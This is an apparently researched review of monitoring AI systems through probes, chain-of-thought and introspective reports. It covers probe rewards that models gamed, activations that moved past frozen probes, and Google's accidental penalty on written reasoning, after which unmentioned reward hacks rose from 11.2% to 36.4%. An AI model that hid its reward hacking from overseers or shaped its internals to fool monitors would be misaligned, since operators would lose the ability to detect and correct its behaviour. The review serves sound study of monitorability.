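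- **The temporal self-model** predicts the agent's internal states five steps ahead.
- **Subjective duration** estimates how long each step "feels" and uses this to adjust how much the agent values later rewards.

In the first design, the agent receives the modules' outputs as extra inputs, which it can learn to use or ignore, so the design does not guarantee that the modules are read-only. The first two modules have auxiliary losses, each with a weight of 0.05, and the gradients from these losses reach the shared network. The third has no loss of its own and learns only through its effect on the value of later rewards.

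Xie trained each kind of agent with 20 random seeds and measured how much food it ate per death. In a harder, changing world, predators alternated between fast and slow phases, observations were noisy, and 30% of the food contained poison. The three controls were agents with no modules, agents with no modules but a larger network to match the size of the agents with modules, and agents whose modules learned to predict random targets. The table gives average scores, and its last row is for a later design.

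| Agent | Parameters | Standard world, 10,000 steps | Standard world, 50,000 steps | Changing world, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modules | 26,700 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| Add-on modules | 37,400 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| Modules with random targets | matched | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| Larger network, no modules | 38,649 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Modules wired into decisions | 38,400 | not run | 1.56 | 1.08 |

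Models with the add-on modules never scored significantly better than models without them. Scores varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.0. With 20 seeds in each condition, a test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

The module outputs explain the result better than the scores do. In one agent that Xie examined closely, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of only 0.002 over 10,000 steps. The largest standard deviation for any seed was 0.0051. The attention to each level barely changed either, even around deaths. Subjective duration adjusted the discount factor, which sets the value of later rewards, but only within the range 0.99009 to 0.99027.

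Xie also changed the confidence output by 0.5, about 100 times its largest standard deviation, and compared the agent's action probabilities before and after, π and π′:

KL(π ‖ π′) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π′(a)]

This quantity is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Its average was below 10⁻⁵, so the agent had learned to ignore its confidence signal. For an agent equally likely to take any of the three actions, a value of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to changing the probability of one action by about 0.2 percentage points.

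The modules did learn, since their prediction errors fell and the self-model predicted the slow level better than the fast one. But they computed their outputs from internal states the agent already had, and the outputs were delayed and less detailed than those states. Training therefore put little pressure on the agent to rely on the outputs.

In the changing world, agents with add-on modules scored lower than agents without them, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Xie suggests that the auxiliary losses pulled the shared weights towards states that were easy to predict and away from states useful for choosing actions. The auxiliary term did the same to w in the one-weight example. The experiment did not include agents with the same modules and blocked gradients, which would have isolated this effect.

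### Wiring the modules into decisions

Xie then made the agent depend on the modules in three ways. Low confidence increased the training bonus for exploring. The levels, which had previously exchanged information every ten steps, now did so when surprise exceeded a learned threshold. The self-model's predictions became a direct input to the part of the network that chooses actions.

In the changing world, the rewired agents scored 1.08 after 50,000 steps and the add-on agents scored 0.90, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.06). The rewired agents did better on 13 of the 20 seeds. The paper concludes that self-monitoring should be on the decision pathway rather than beside it.

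The evidence for this advice is weak. The rewired agents did not significantly outperform agents with no modules (1.03, p = 0.67). The larger network without modules scored higher still, at 1.18, although that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.40). The rewiring may therefore only have undone any harm the add-on modules caused. After 10,000 steps in the same world, the rewired agents scored slightly lower than the add-on ones.

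The rewiring also doubled the number of inputs to the part that chooses actions, which added about 1,000 weights. The extra inputs came from the self-model's connection, which also accounted for most of the gain. Agents with only that connection scored 1.04, compared with 0.96 for agents with only the confidence connection and 0.94 for agents with only the surprise connection. Xie notes that a control with random inputs of the same size would show whether the self-model's predictions mattered or only the extra capacity.

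The confidence connection is a training signal, so it isn't really part of the decision either. It multiplies the exploration bonus in the loss by 1.5 − c, where c is the average confidence. If confidence stayed near 0.47, as it did in the add-on agent, the multiplier would stay near 1.03 and have almost no effect.

A monitor connected to a decision can affect it, but can improve it only by providing information the agent could not already use. These agents had fewer than 40,000 parameters and operated in a simple environment, so the results are weak evidence about whether larger models would benefit. Whether language models have any awareness of their own states is a separate question.

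### Repairing tasks and choosing checkpoints

A reading can also affect training when a person acts on it. For example, a developer could correct the mismatched translations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in Claude's training data, and then train again. If a probe suggests that an agent is exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring, an engineer can read the flagged sessions and repair the scoring program. The new training run uses the repaired program, and the probe's score is not part of the reward. A false alarm takes up some of the engineer's time but doesn't affect what the model learns.

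Readings can also help an engineer choose between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in training. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, studied a probe that could do this. The project used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on the Countdown puzzle, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers, using each once, into an equation that reaches a target. A program can check the answer exactly, so the researchers always knew when the probe was wrong.

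Researchers trained a probe on the activations at the end of the model's written reasoning to predict whether the next answer would be correct. After reinforcement learning with the checking program as the reward, the probe's AUROC was about 0.98 on held-out problems, and its average score was within 0.4 percentage points of the model's overall accuracy. A probe fitted to the model before this training still had an AUROC of 0.953 afterwards. An engineer could therefore compare checkpoints from such a run without checking every answer.

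When an engineer chooses the checkpoint with the best monitor reading, that reading tends to overstate how good the checkpoint is. Suppose eight checkpoints are equally good, and random error in their readings has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best reading will be about 2.8 points too high on average. The engineer needs to test the chosen checkpoint on fresh examples, preferably with a different measure, to find out how good it is.

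Yeung and Ramaswamy also used the probe to choose among 16 answers to each problem, which raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. They call this read-only because it does not change the weights, but it fails the removal test because the probe decides which answer the user receives.

### Choosing training examples

Researchers can also use a probe to choose which responses a model learns from. In another experiment, Yeung and Ramaswamy had the model write eight responses to each problem during training and kept the four that the probe rated highest. The checking program still supplied the reward. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points compared with ordinary training, which could be chance. The effect on style was clearer. The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which means that some responses contained no answer.

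In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then used a probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment. Preference training made the least toxic reply more likely relative to the most toxic one. For comparison, they used a text classifier to pick the pairs in another run. They then tested held-out probes, which were fitted before the training but not used in it, and new probes fitted to the trained model.

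| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Average of ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic, so all three methods helped. The rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is only three replies. The comparison also favours the text classifier, since the same classifier judged the final replies.

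The probes worked better after training on pairs chosen by probes than after training on pairs chosen by the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer one reply over another according to a probe helps preserve the model's representation of the difference. This explanation is speculative, and each result comes from a single run.

### Rewarding corrections that a probe approves

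Prasad and colleagues built a system to reduce hallucinations in which part of the reward comes from probes that score the model's attempts to correct or retract flagged claims. They trained the probes on examples labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which could also score the attempts directly. During reinforcement learning, the probes approximated its judgements.

Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search for the same steps would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The reward for each attempt was a product:

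reward = legibility × substance × probe score

The original model read the text and judged its legibility and its substance, meaning whether it stayed on topic. The reward multiplied these scores by the probe's score, so an unreadable or off-topic correction earned little even if the probe scored it highly. The researchers also kept the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40, since retracting a claim is easier than finding the right fact.

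The probes read a frozen copy of the original model while it processed the correction, not the model in training. The model in training could raise its reward only by changing the text, because its own activations never reached the probes.

The 58% reduction in hallucinations included corrections inserted while the model was writing. The untrained model, with the same monitor and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Training probably accounts for a good part of the difference, although the complete system also chose the best of 32 attempted corrections. Ten points of the reduction came from the model making fewer false claims by itself, which was a side effect because training rewarded the corrections, not the original answers.

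Prasad and colleagues checked some obvious ways the reward could have risen without the answers getting better. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not just become vaguer. In blind comparisons of answers from the two models, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, but MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

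The reward probes also selected good corrections about equally well when they were applied to the trained model instead of the frozen copy, so training had apparently not made the model unreadable to them. But many errors remained. The monitor detected 56% of the model's hallucinations, and of those the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

Gemini labelled the training examples for the probes and also graded the final results. If it made a systematic mistake, the probes could learn that mistake and Gemini could miss it when grading. The researchers checked many labels by hand, which reduces this risk. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, another 2026 paper, also uses internal signals as a training reward, for systems that look up documents before answering.

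### Why a rewarded measure can stop tracking behaviour

Before training, a probe's score may be a good guide to behaviour because the two usually change together. Training can change one without the other. Suppose a reading is the sum of b, the improvement in the behaviour, and e, a change in something else that the probe responds to. Changing either has a cost, and training maximises:

b + e − 5b² − 0.5e²

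The best values are b = 0.1 and e = 1. The reading rises by 1.1, but only 0.1 of this is an improvement in behaviour. Training mostly changes e because e is easier to change, even though e may hardly have varied in the data used to test the probe. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

Yeung and Ramaswamy observed this when they made the Countdown probe the only source of reward. One run began with the model they had already trained on correct answers, and the other with an earlier version. The checking program still scored the answers, but its scores did not affect training. The probe's scores and the program's scores both run from 0 to 1.

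| Training step | Later model: probe | Later model: checker | Earlier model: probe | Earlier model: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The probe had partly learned to recognise a style of writing that often accompanied correct solutions. In the run from the earlier model, every response ended up in that style, whether or not its arithmetic was right. The correlation between style and correctness fell from 0.32 in the ordinary model to 0.03.

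In the run with the later model, an engineer who chose a checkpoint by probe score would pick the last of the five, which had the worst score from the checker. The probe had predicted accuracy very well until training used its score as a reward.

Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's score prevented the collapse. The combined score for a wrong answer was then at most 0.1, however high the probe's score. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with the checker alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The design also needs a checker, and many of the tasks where a probe would be most useful don't have one.

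Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect on accuracy before this training, but afterwards, at one strength, accuracy was 8.3 points higher than with a random direction. They interpret this as evidence that the model had begun to use the probe's direction. The result is too weak to establish a change. The test had only 97 examples, so the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, and at twice the strength the probe's direction did worse than the random one.

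It is unclear why the probe reward worked for Prasad and colleagues but not for Yeung and Ramaswamy. Prasad and colleagues read activations from a frozen copy, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy read them from a model that they kept updating to the latest checkpoint. This may not explain the difference, because the Countdown model raised its score largely by changing its text, and a frozen copy would have processed the changed text too. Prasad and colleagues also used a larger model, a reward with other parts, and training examples that contrasted good and bad corrections, any of which may have helped. They acknowledge that with more training, their reward might still stop tracking the truth.

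### Putting the probe in the loss

Reinforcement learning uses a reading as a score. An engineer can also include the probe in the loss and let the gradient pass through it, which tells the optimiser how to change the activations to lower the reading. Wehner and Fritz tried this while training Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments:

L = L(text) + λ · p(toxic)

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the text, and p(toxic) is the probe's estimate of the probability that the activations are toxic. Without the penalty, the share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38%. With the penalty, it rose to 35%, a small difference that could easily be noise with 100 prompts and one run. Probes fitted after training still detected toxicity with an AUROC of at least 0.957.

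*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) made probes the only signal for improving behaviour. One part of the study tried to make two models less harmful. The researchers had removed one model's tendency to refuse requests, and the other had never learned to refuse. Another part tried to make Qwen3-14B more honest under pressure. The loss at each token was zero only if the probe's score z was at or below −1:

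loss = max(0, 1 + z)

A second term penalised changes in how the model answered ordinary requests. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, with harmfulness scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had moved to the side of the boundary that the probes classified as safe. When the researchers refitted the probes throughout training, harmfulness fell substantially.

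They measured honesty by how often the model avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs. The score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. They chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 questions that produced these figures, so the scores are probably a little too high. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.47 to 0.75, but the differences between types of probe could be noise.

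A better monitor reading did not always produce the response an operator would want. In the harmfulness tests, the models at the selected checkpoints explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that a very good dish can be called a "bomb". Many other responses were broken text. A probe that detects harmful content can't specify what the model should write instead. The honesty training did not have this problem, and the model's answers stayed coherent as it challenged false premises.

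*The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, sets out a long-running objection to training on internal readings. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, because if they also train on the technique they use to detect misbehaviour, the model learns to hide what the technique detects, and the technique fails when they most need it. The results with frozen probes confirm part of this concern. But after training with refitted probes, new probes detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 and harmfulness with 0.85 to 0.90, close to the values before training.

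*Alignment via Training Against Probes* takes these figures as evidence that training on internals does not have to undermine later monitoring. The test examples came from the same labelled collections as the examples for the probes, so the figures are a better test of whether the model still represents harm and dishonesty in such texts than of whether a probe would catch the lies the model still tells. The paper also leaves open whether the result would hold under stronger training. An engineer who relies on this approach should therefore keep some measure of behaviour out of the training entirely.

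### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google published evidence that a model's written reasoning can become a less reliable source of information when training penalises it. The evidence concerns text, not activations. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's safety work on its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

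In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the reported results. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

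If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end:

unmentioned hacks: 100 × 0.112 ≈ 11 → 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

mentioned hacks: 100 × 0.888 ≈ 89 → 126 × 0.636 ≈ 80

Hacking had risen by 26%, but someone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would conclude that it had fallen by about 10%.

In a comparable run, Google excluded the reasoning from the penalty's input, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This supports the view that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop, although it is only one comparison. The affected run was not part of any production model.

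The blog post *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that reinforcement learning made written reasoning less useful to monitors in some earlier studies, but that the overall evidence is mixed. A similar accident happened more than once at Anthropic. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is chain of thought, or written reasoning) warns that such accidents make later assessments harder to interpret, because a bad action might look like an honest mistake when the reasoning no longer reveals the intention. If developers use the affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, that model could inherit the problem. The post adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on written reasoning.

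Training against activations may not have the same effect. A model can leave a thought out of its text and still need the corresponding internal state to do the task. But it may not need the particular direction that a probe reads. We can't tell from Google's accident how often either happens.

### Checking the monitor again after training

A monitor can become less accurate after training even if nobody used its readings, because training changes the activations it reads. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study in which refitted probes stayed accurate after reinforcement learning, but the direction they read had rotated. A probe fitted before training may then give poor readings even though the activations still contain the information. The paper also cites a finding that engineers can train on the score of a probe fitted beforehand and still largely rely on that probe, provided the optimiser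 receives only the score and not the probe's gradient. The Countdown probe is an exception, because it failed as a reward even though no gradient passed through it.

Comparing an old probe with a refitted one can help locate the problem. If both work, the information is still in the same place. If only the refitted probe works, the information has moved or changed form. If both fail, the model may no longer represent the property in a form this type of probe can read, or the labels may be wrong for the new situation. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a probe from before training, used purely as a monitor, could still recover the truth from the activations of models that had learned to give the same verdict every time.

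A probe's training labels can also make it seem to fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses truth probes that seemed to fail after reinforcement learning, even though the probes were never used in that training. One had an AUROC of 0.261. Suppose an engineer trains a truth probe only on cases where the model is told to give the true answer and does. "This answer is true" and "this is the answer I was told to give" then have the same label in every case, so the probe can learn either. When the model is told to lie, the two labels are opposites, so a probe that detects the instructed answer with an AUROC of 0.739 will detect the truth with an AUROC of 0.261.

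Refitting a truth probe after training doesn't make it reliable if the true answer and the instructed answer are the same in every new example. In one test from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a refitted probe and a frozen one both scored perfectly on new examples of instructed truth-telling. On another set of cases, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Engineers who refit a probe therefore need examples in which the two answers differ.

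## Asking the model to report its own states

An operator can ask the model about its internal state, such as how sure it is of an answer, instead of fitting a probe. The model's reply is called an introspective report. This method requires no labelled activations and can cover states that no engineer thought to label. But models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so a model can write a fluent report that is unrelated to its activations.

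Asking a model about its own states is read-only if software copies the finished conversation, asks the question in the copy and then discards the copy. The original answer and everything after it stay the same. If the question is part of the ongoing conversation, attention heads can use the report when the model computes later tokens, so a model that has just written "I am not sure" may hedge or change its answer.

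A copy of the model recomputes the activations from the text, and they match the originals if the text is identical. But if someone steered the original run, the copy's activations reflect the steering only through its effect on the text.

### What makes a report more than a guess

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for an introspective report:

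- **Accuracy.** The description of the state is correct.
- **Grounding.** The report would change if the state were different.
- **Internality.** The state influences the report directly, and the model does not infer it from text it has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the state as a state. An urge to write "love" is not enough, but a representation of "a thought about love" is.

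Engineers can test grounding in the same way that they test whether a state is causally used. With x for the text, h and h′ for two internal states and R for the report, a grounded report satisfies:

P(R | x, h) ≠ P(R | x, h′)

A grounded report may still contain no information beyond what we could learn from the transcript, and the same is true of a probe's reading. The second test is therefore whether the report is more accurate than the best outside observer's guess.

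In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a report can depend on hidden states without involving introspection in the strong sense. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large could detect tampering without representing anything about the model's own states. An operator might be happy with such a rule, but it would detect only one kind of problem, and its success would be no reason to trust the model's answers to other questions about itself.

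### Injected concepts

Lindsey tested grounding in Claude models by planting known concepts in their activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activation at the end of a prompt asking the model to talk about that word and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added one of the resulting vectors to the residual stream, and asked whether the model detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection and named the concept. The model also had to report the injection before the word appeared in its response, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from the odd word in its own text.

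Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one, so their false-alarm rates are probably below about 3%. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push towards agreement.

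Most trials failed. The model did not report weak injections, and strong ones dominated its response. After an injection of "ocean", it responded that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, "yes" answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the concept. An operator investigating a real incident would usually have to ask a similarly general question, with no hint of what to ask about.

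Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and notes that models never encounter such injections in training or normal use. The experiments used only a few prompts, and the vectors may carry meanings besides the intended word. The evidence for the fourth condition is only indirect.

A model may also detect an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections in its text while the logit lens showed signs of detection in the residual stream. These signs faded in the last layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

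### Noticing that something is odd

An injected vector is unusual, so a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting anything out of the ordinary. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classed these trials as injections. Even when the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

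This is good evidence that the models could not identify the source of the disturbance, but weaker evidence that they had no access to their own states, since an obsessive prompt disturbs those states too. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine self-monitor could represent a state without identifying its source.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested more specifically whether a model can locate a change to its internal states. The researchers showed a model ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector at one of them or at none, and asked it to name the altered position or answer "none". The text was the same in every case, so someone reading only the text would have to guess, with a 10% chance of picking the right position. The researchers scored the first token of the answer, before the model had written anything it could use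 as evidence.

| Model | Altered position named correctly | "None" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages cover six ways of labelling the positions, and the results varied widely between them. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama reported an alteration in 87% of the trials that had none. The tests also used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the figures would be lower for arbitrary concepts.

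Zou and colleagues then traced how the change reached the answer. A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. When the researchers redirected the later heads to a different token, the models most often named that token's position instead. This result satisfies the grounding condition better than any of the free-form reports, because it identifies some of the components that carry the state into the report. The mechanism may still be a specialised anomaly detector. Zou and colleagues count such a detector as introspective access if it responds to an internal change and the report does not merely put that change into words.

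### Words the model did not choose

Lindsey also tested self-access with a more natural task. The model had to say which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. If Lindsey injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it.

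Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to compare the forced answer with an earlier internal prediction of what it would say. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the network, where injection had not worked well in the previous experiment, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

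The model's claim "I meant to say that" depended on an internal state, but the reasons it gave were invented and false. A model's explanation of why it did something can therefore be false even when its claim that it meant to do it depends on an internal state.

### Reports about competing beliefs

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested models' reports about a state that arises without an injection. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions with a false suggestion, for example that the capital of France is New York. To measure how strongly a model represented each answer, they copied its activations into a separate run that turns them into text, and counted how often the answer appeared. They call this share the answer's belief dominance.

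They divided the scores into low, middle and high. Each model then saw 30 labelled examples and had to give the label for new questions. The label was described to the model only as the activation of its "brain". Accuracy was between 0.42 and 0.54, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

Random guessing is a lenient baseline because the labels were not equally common. If a share p of the cases has the most common label, a predictor that always gives that label has a macro-F1 score, the average F1 over the three labels, of:

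macro-F1 = 2p / (3(1 + p))

The paper gives this predictor a macro-F1 score of 0.17 to 0.24, which corresponds to p between about 34% and 56%. Always giving the most common label might therefore have been as accurate as some of the models. The models' macro-F1 scores of 0.40 to 0.46 are better evidence that they had learned something.

The models may have learned to predict the labels from the question itself. Singh and colleagues predicted the same labels with a linear classifier that used only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. Its accuracy was 0.48 to 0.57. The comparison is uneven, because the classifier had a training set drawn from 450 examples and the models were given 30, but it shows that much of the answer was available without access to the model's later activations. However, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found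 that each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's when the two differed.

They also added a hidden state that encoded the false answer to the activations at later tokens of the question, leaving the text unchanged. Gemma's "high" ratings for that answer rose from 17% to 47%, and Llama's rose from 7% to 24%. Averaged over both models and both answers, the reported label moved by 0.52 in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 when the added hidden state was about something unrelated.

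These reports were grounded, but they may not have involved any monitoring. Adding a representation of New York makes New York more prominent in the computation, much as another mention in the prompt would, and a model that rates prominent answers highly would respond to either change. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that they chose the added state with the same method that produced the labels.

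### Thinking about a word on request

Lindsey's last experiment tested whether models can control their internal states, rather than report them. Models copied out a sentence under instructions to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". In every Claude model tested, activations were more similar to the word's vector when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Even when told not to, most models represented the word more strongly than other, unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as instructing the model to do so.

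Other researchers have since repeated the test on 14 open models with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters. Every model showed the effect, with no clear trend by size. If the effect required sophisticated self-awareness, we would expect the smallest models not to show it. A simpler explanation, which Lindsey also proposed, is that "think about" marks the word as worth attending to. Attention heads then carry some of the word's representation to the tokens of the sentence, as they would if the model had to write about aquariums.

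In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback helps a model control its activations. After each sentence it wrote, the model saw a score computed from its own activations, and it had to raise or lower that score. By the twentieth turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its score by an average of 24 points on a scale of about 100. When it saw scores computed from other models' activations instead, it moved them by similar amounts. It had therefore probably learned which sentences raised or lowered the score, which it could do without access to its own activations.

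In a second experiment, the sentence stayed the same and only the feedback varied. Seven of ten models showed no control. In the other three, readings differed by up to 2 points between instructions to raise the score and instructions to lower it. That small difference can't come from choosing better sentences, so it is some evidence of real control. If models had reliable control, any reading of their activations would be harder to trust.

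### Whether an outsider predicts as well

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true internal state, so researchers often test self-knowledge by asking models to predict their own behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the idea that a model has an advantage in interpreting itself the privileged access hypothesis. The evidence is mixed, and several recent comparisons favour the outsider or find a tie:

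- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that read a record of their own past behaviour predicted their later behaviour with a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28.
- In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour improved their predictions, but each did equally well when trained to predict the other.
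- *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes models that identified their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. Their reports followed the style of the text, and another model reading the same text did just as well.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports contrary evidence. A model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. This advantage could come from privileged access or from similarity, since other models don't fully share its habits and associations. Lindsey cites earlier work that found no self-prediction advantage beyond what similarity would explain.

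### What stated confidence tracks

Confidence is the self-report that operators use most often. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73, although the researchers measured confidence from the model's words before training and from a probe afterwards.

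They then compared confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is how concentrated its probabilities p are over the M options, where H is entropy, a measure of spread:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Accuracy and consistency can differ widely. If a model gives 97% probability to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy on the question is 0.01 but its consistency is about 0.88.

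On questions similar to the training data, the model's confidence followed its accuracy. On less similar questions, confidence followed consistency, so the model was confident in wrong answers that it gave consistently. For one Qwen model trained on medical questions and tested on unfamiliar medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. For arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

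Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to what an outsider could learn by watching the model answer similar questions. Only consistency tracking carries over to new subjects, but an operator with access to the output probabilities can calculate consistency directly, without asking the model.

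Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, studied confidence that models state in words. A model answered a question and rated its confidence in a separate step. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran calculated:

gap = AUROC(predicting the choice) − AUROC(predicting correctness)

The average gap was 0.16 across eight models, four benchmarks and several prompts and rating formats, but it was close to zero for calibrated output probabilities.

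Stated confidence could predict a model's choice to give or withhold an answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it were an honest estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60% and gave the rest, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly but might predict correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the calibrated probabilities could account for. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

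In Gemma 4, a probe applied just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to withhold it, predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. Steering also shifted the choice, as in the earlier experiments on confidence and abstention. A stated confidence of 90% may therefore reflect an internal state and still mislead users, who will think the answer is probably right when the figure mainly means that the model won't withhold it.

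### Training a separate observer

Developers usually train models to answer questions about the world, not about themselves. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about itself in a new role, the observer, alongside the usual user and assistant roles. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can use the assistant's activations from the whole conversation. Its questions and answers stay out of the assistant's context, so using the observer does not change the assistant's responses.

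In half of the initial training examples, the observer had to predict what the assistant would do. In the other half, it had to explain a response that the assistant had given under an instruction the observer could not see, such as to talk like a pirate. The observer's activations could not contain the real cause, so these examples taught it to infer causes from the text of the conversation.

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The table gives mean AUROCs without written reasoning.

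| Who reports | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant given the same training, without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Model trained to answer questions from activations | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

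The paper takes the last row as evidence of privileged access, since those models had the same training examples but not the assistant's weights. But both did much worse than an outside model that read the transcripts without this training, so the training may not have suited them. A fairer comparison is between the assistant and that untrained model, where the assistant's advantage is 0.079. When both wrote out their reasoning first, their scores were almost the same, at 0.823 and 0.822. The paper suggests that this format gave coarser scores. The set for cheating on code also had only 40 examples.

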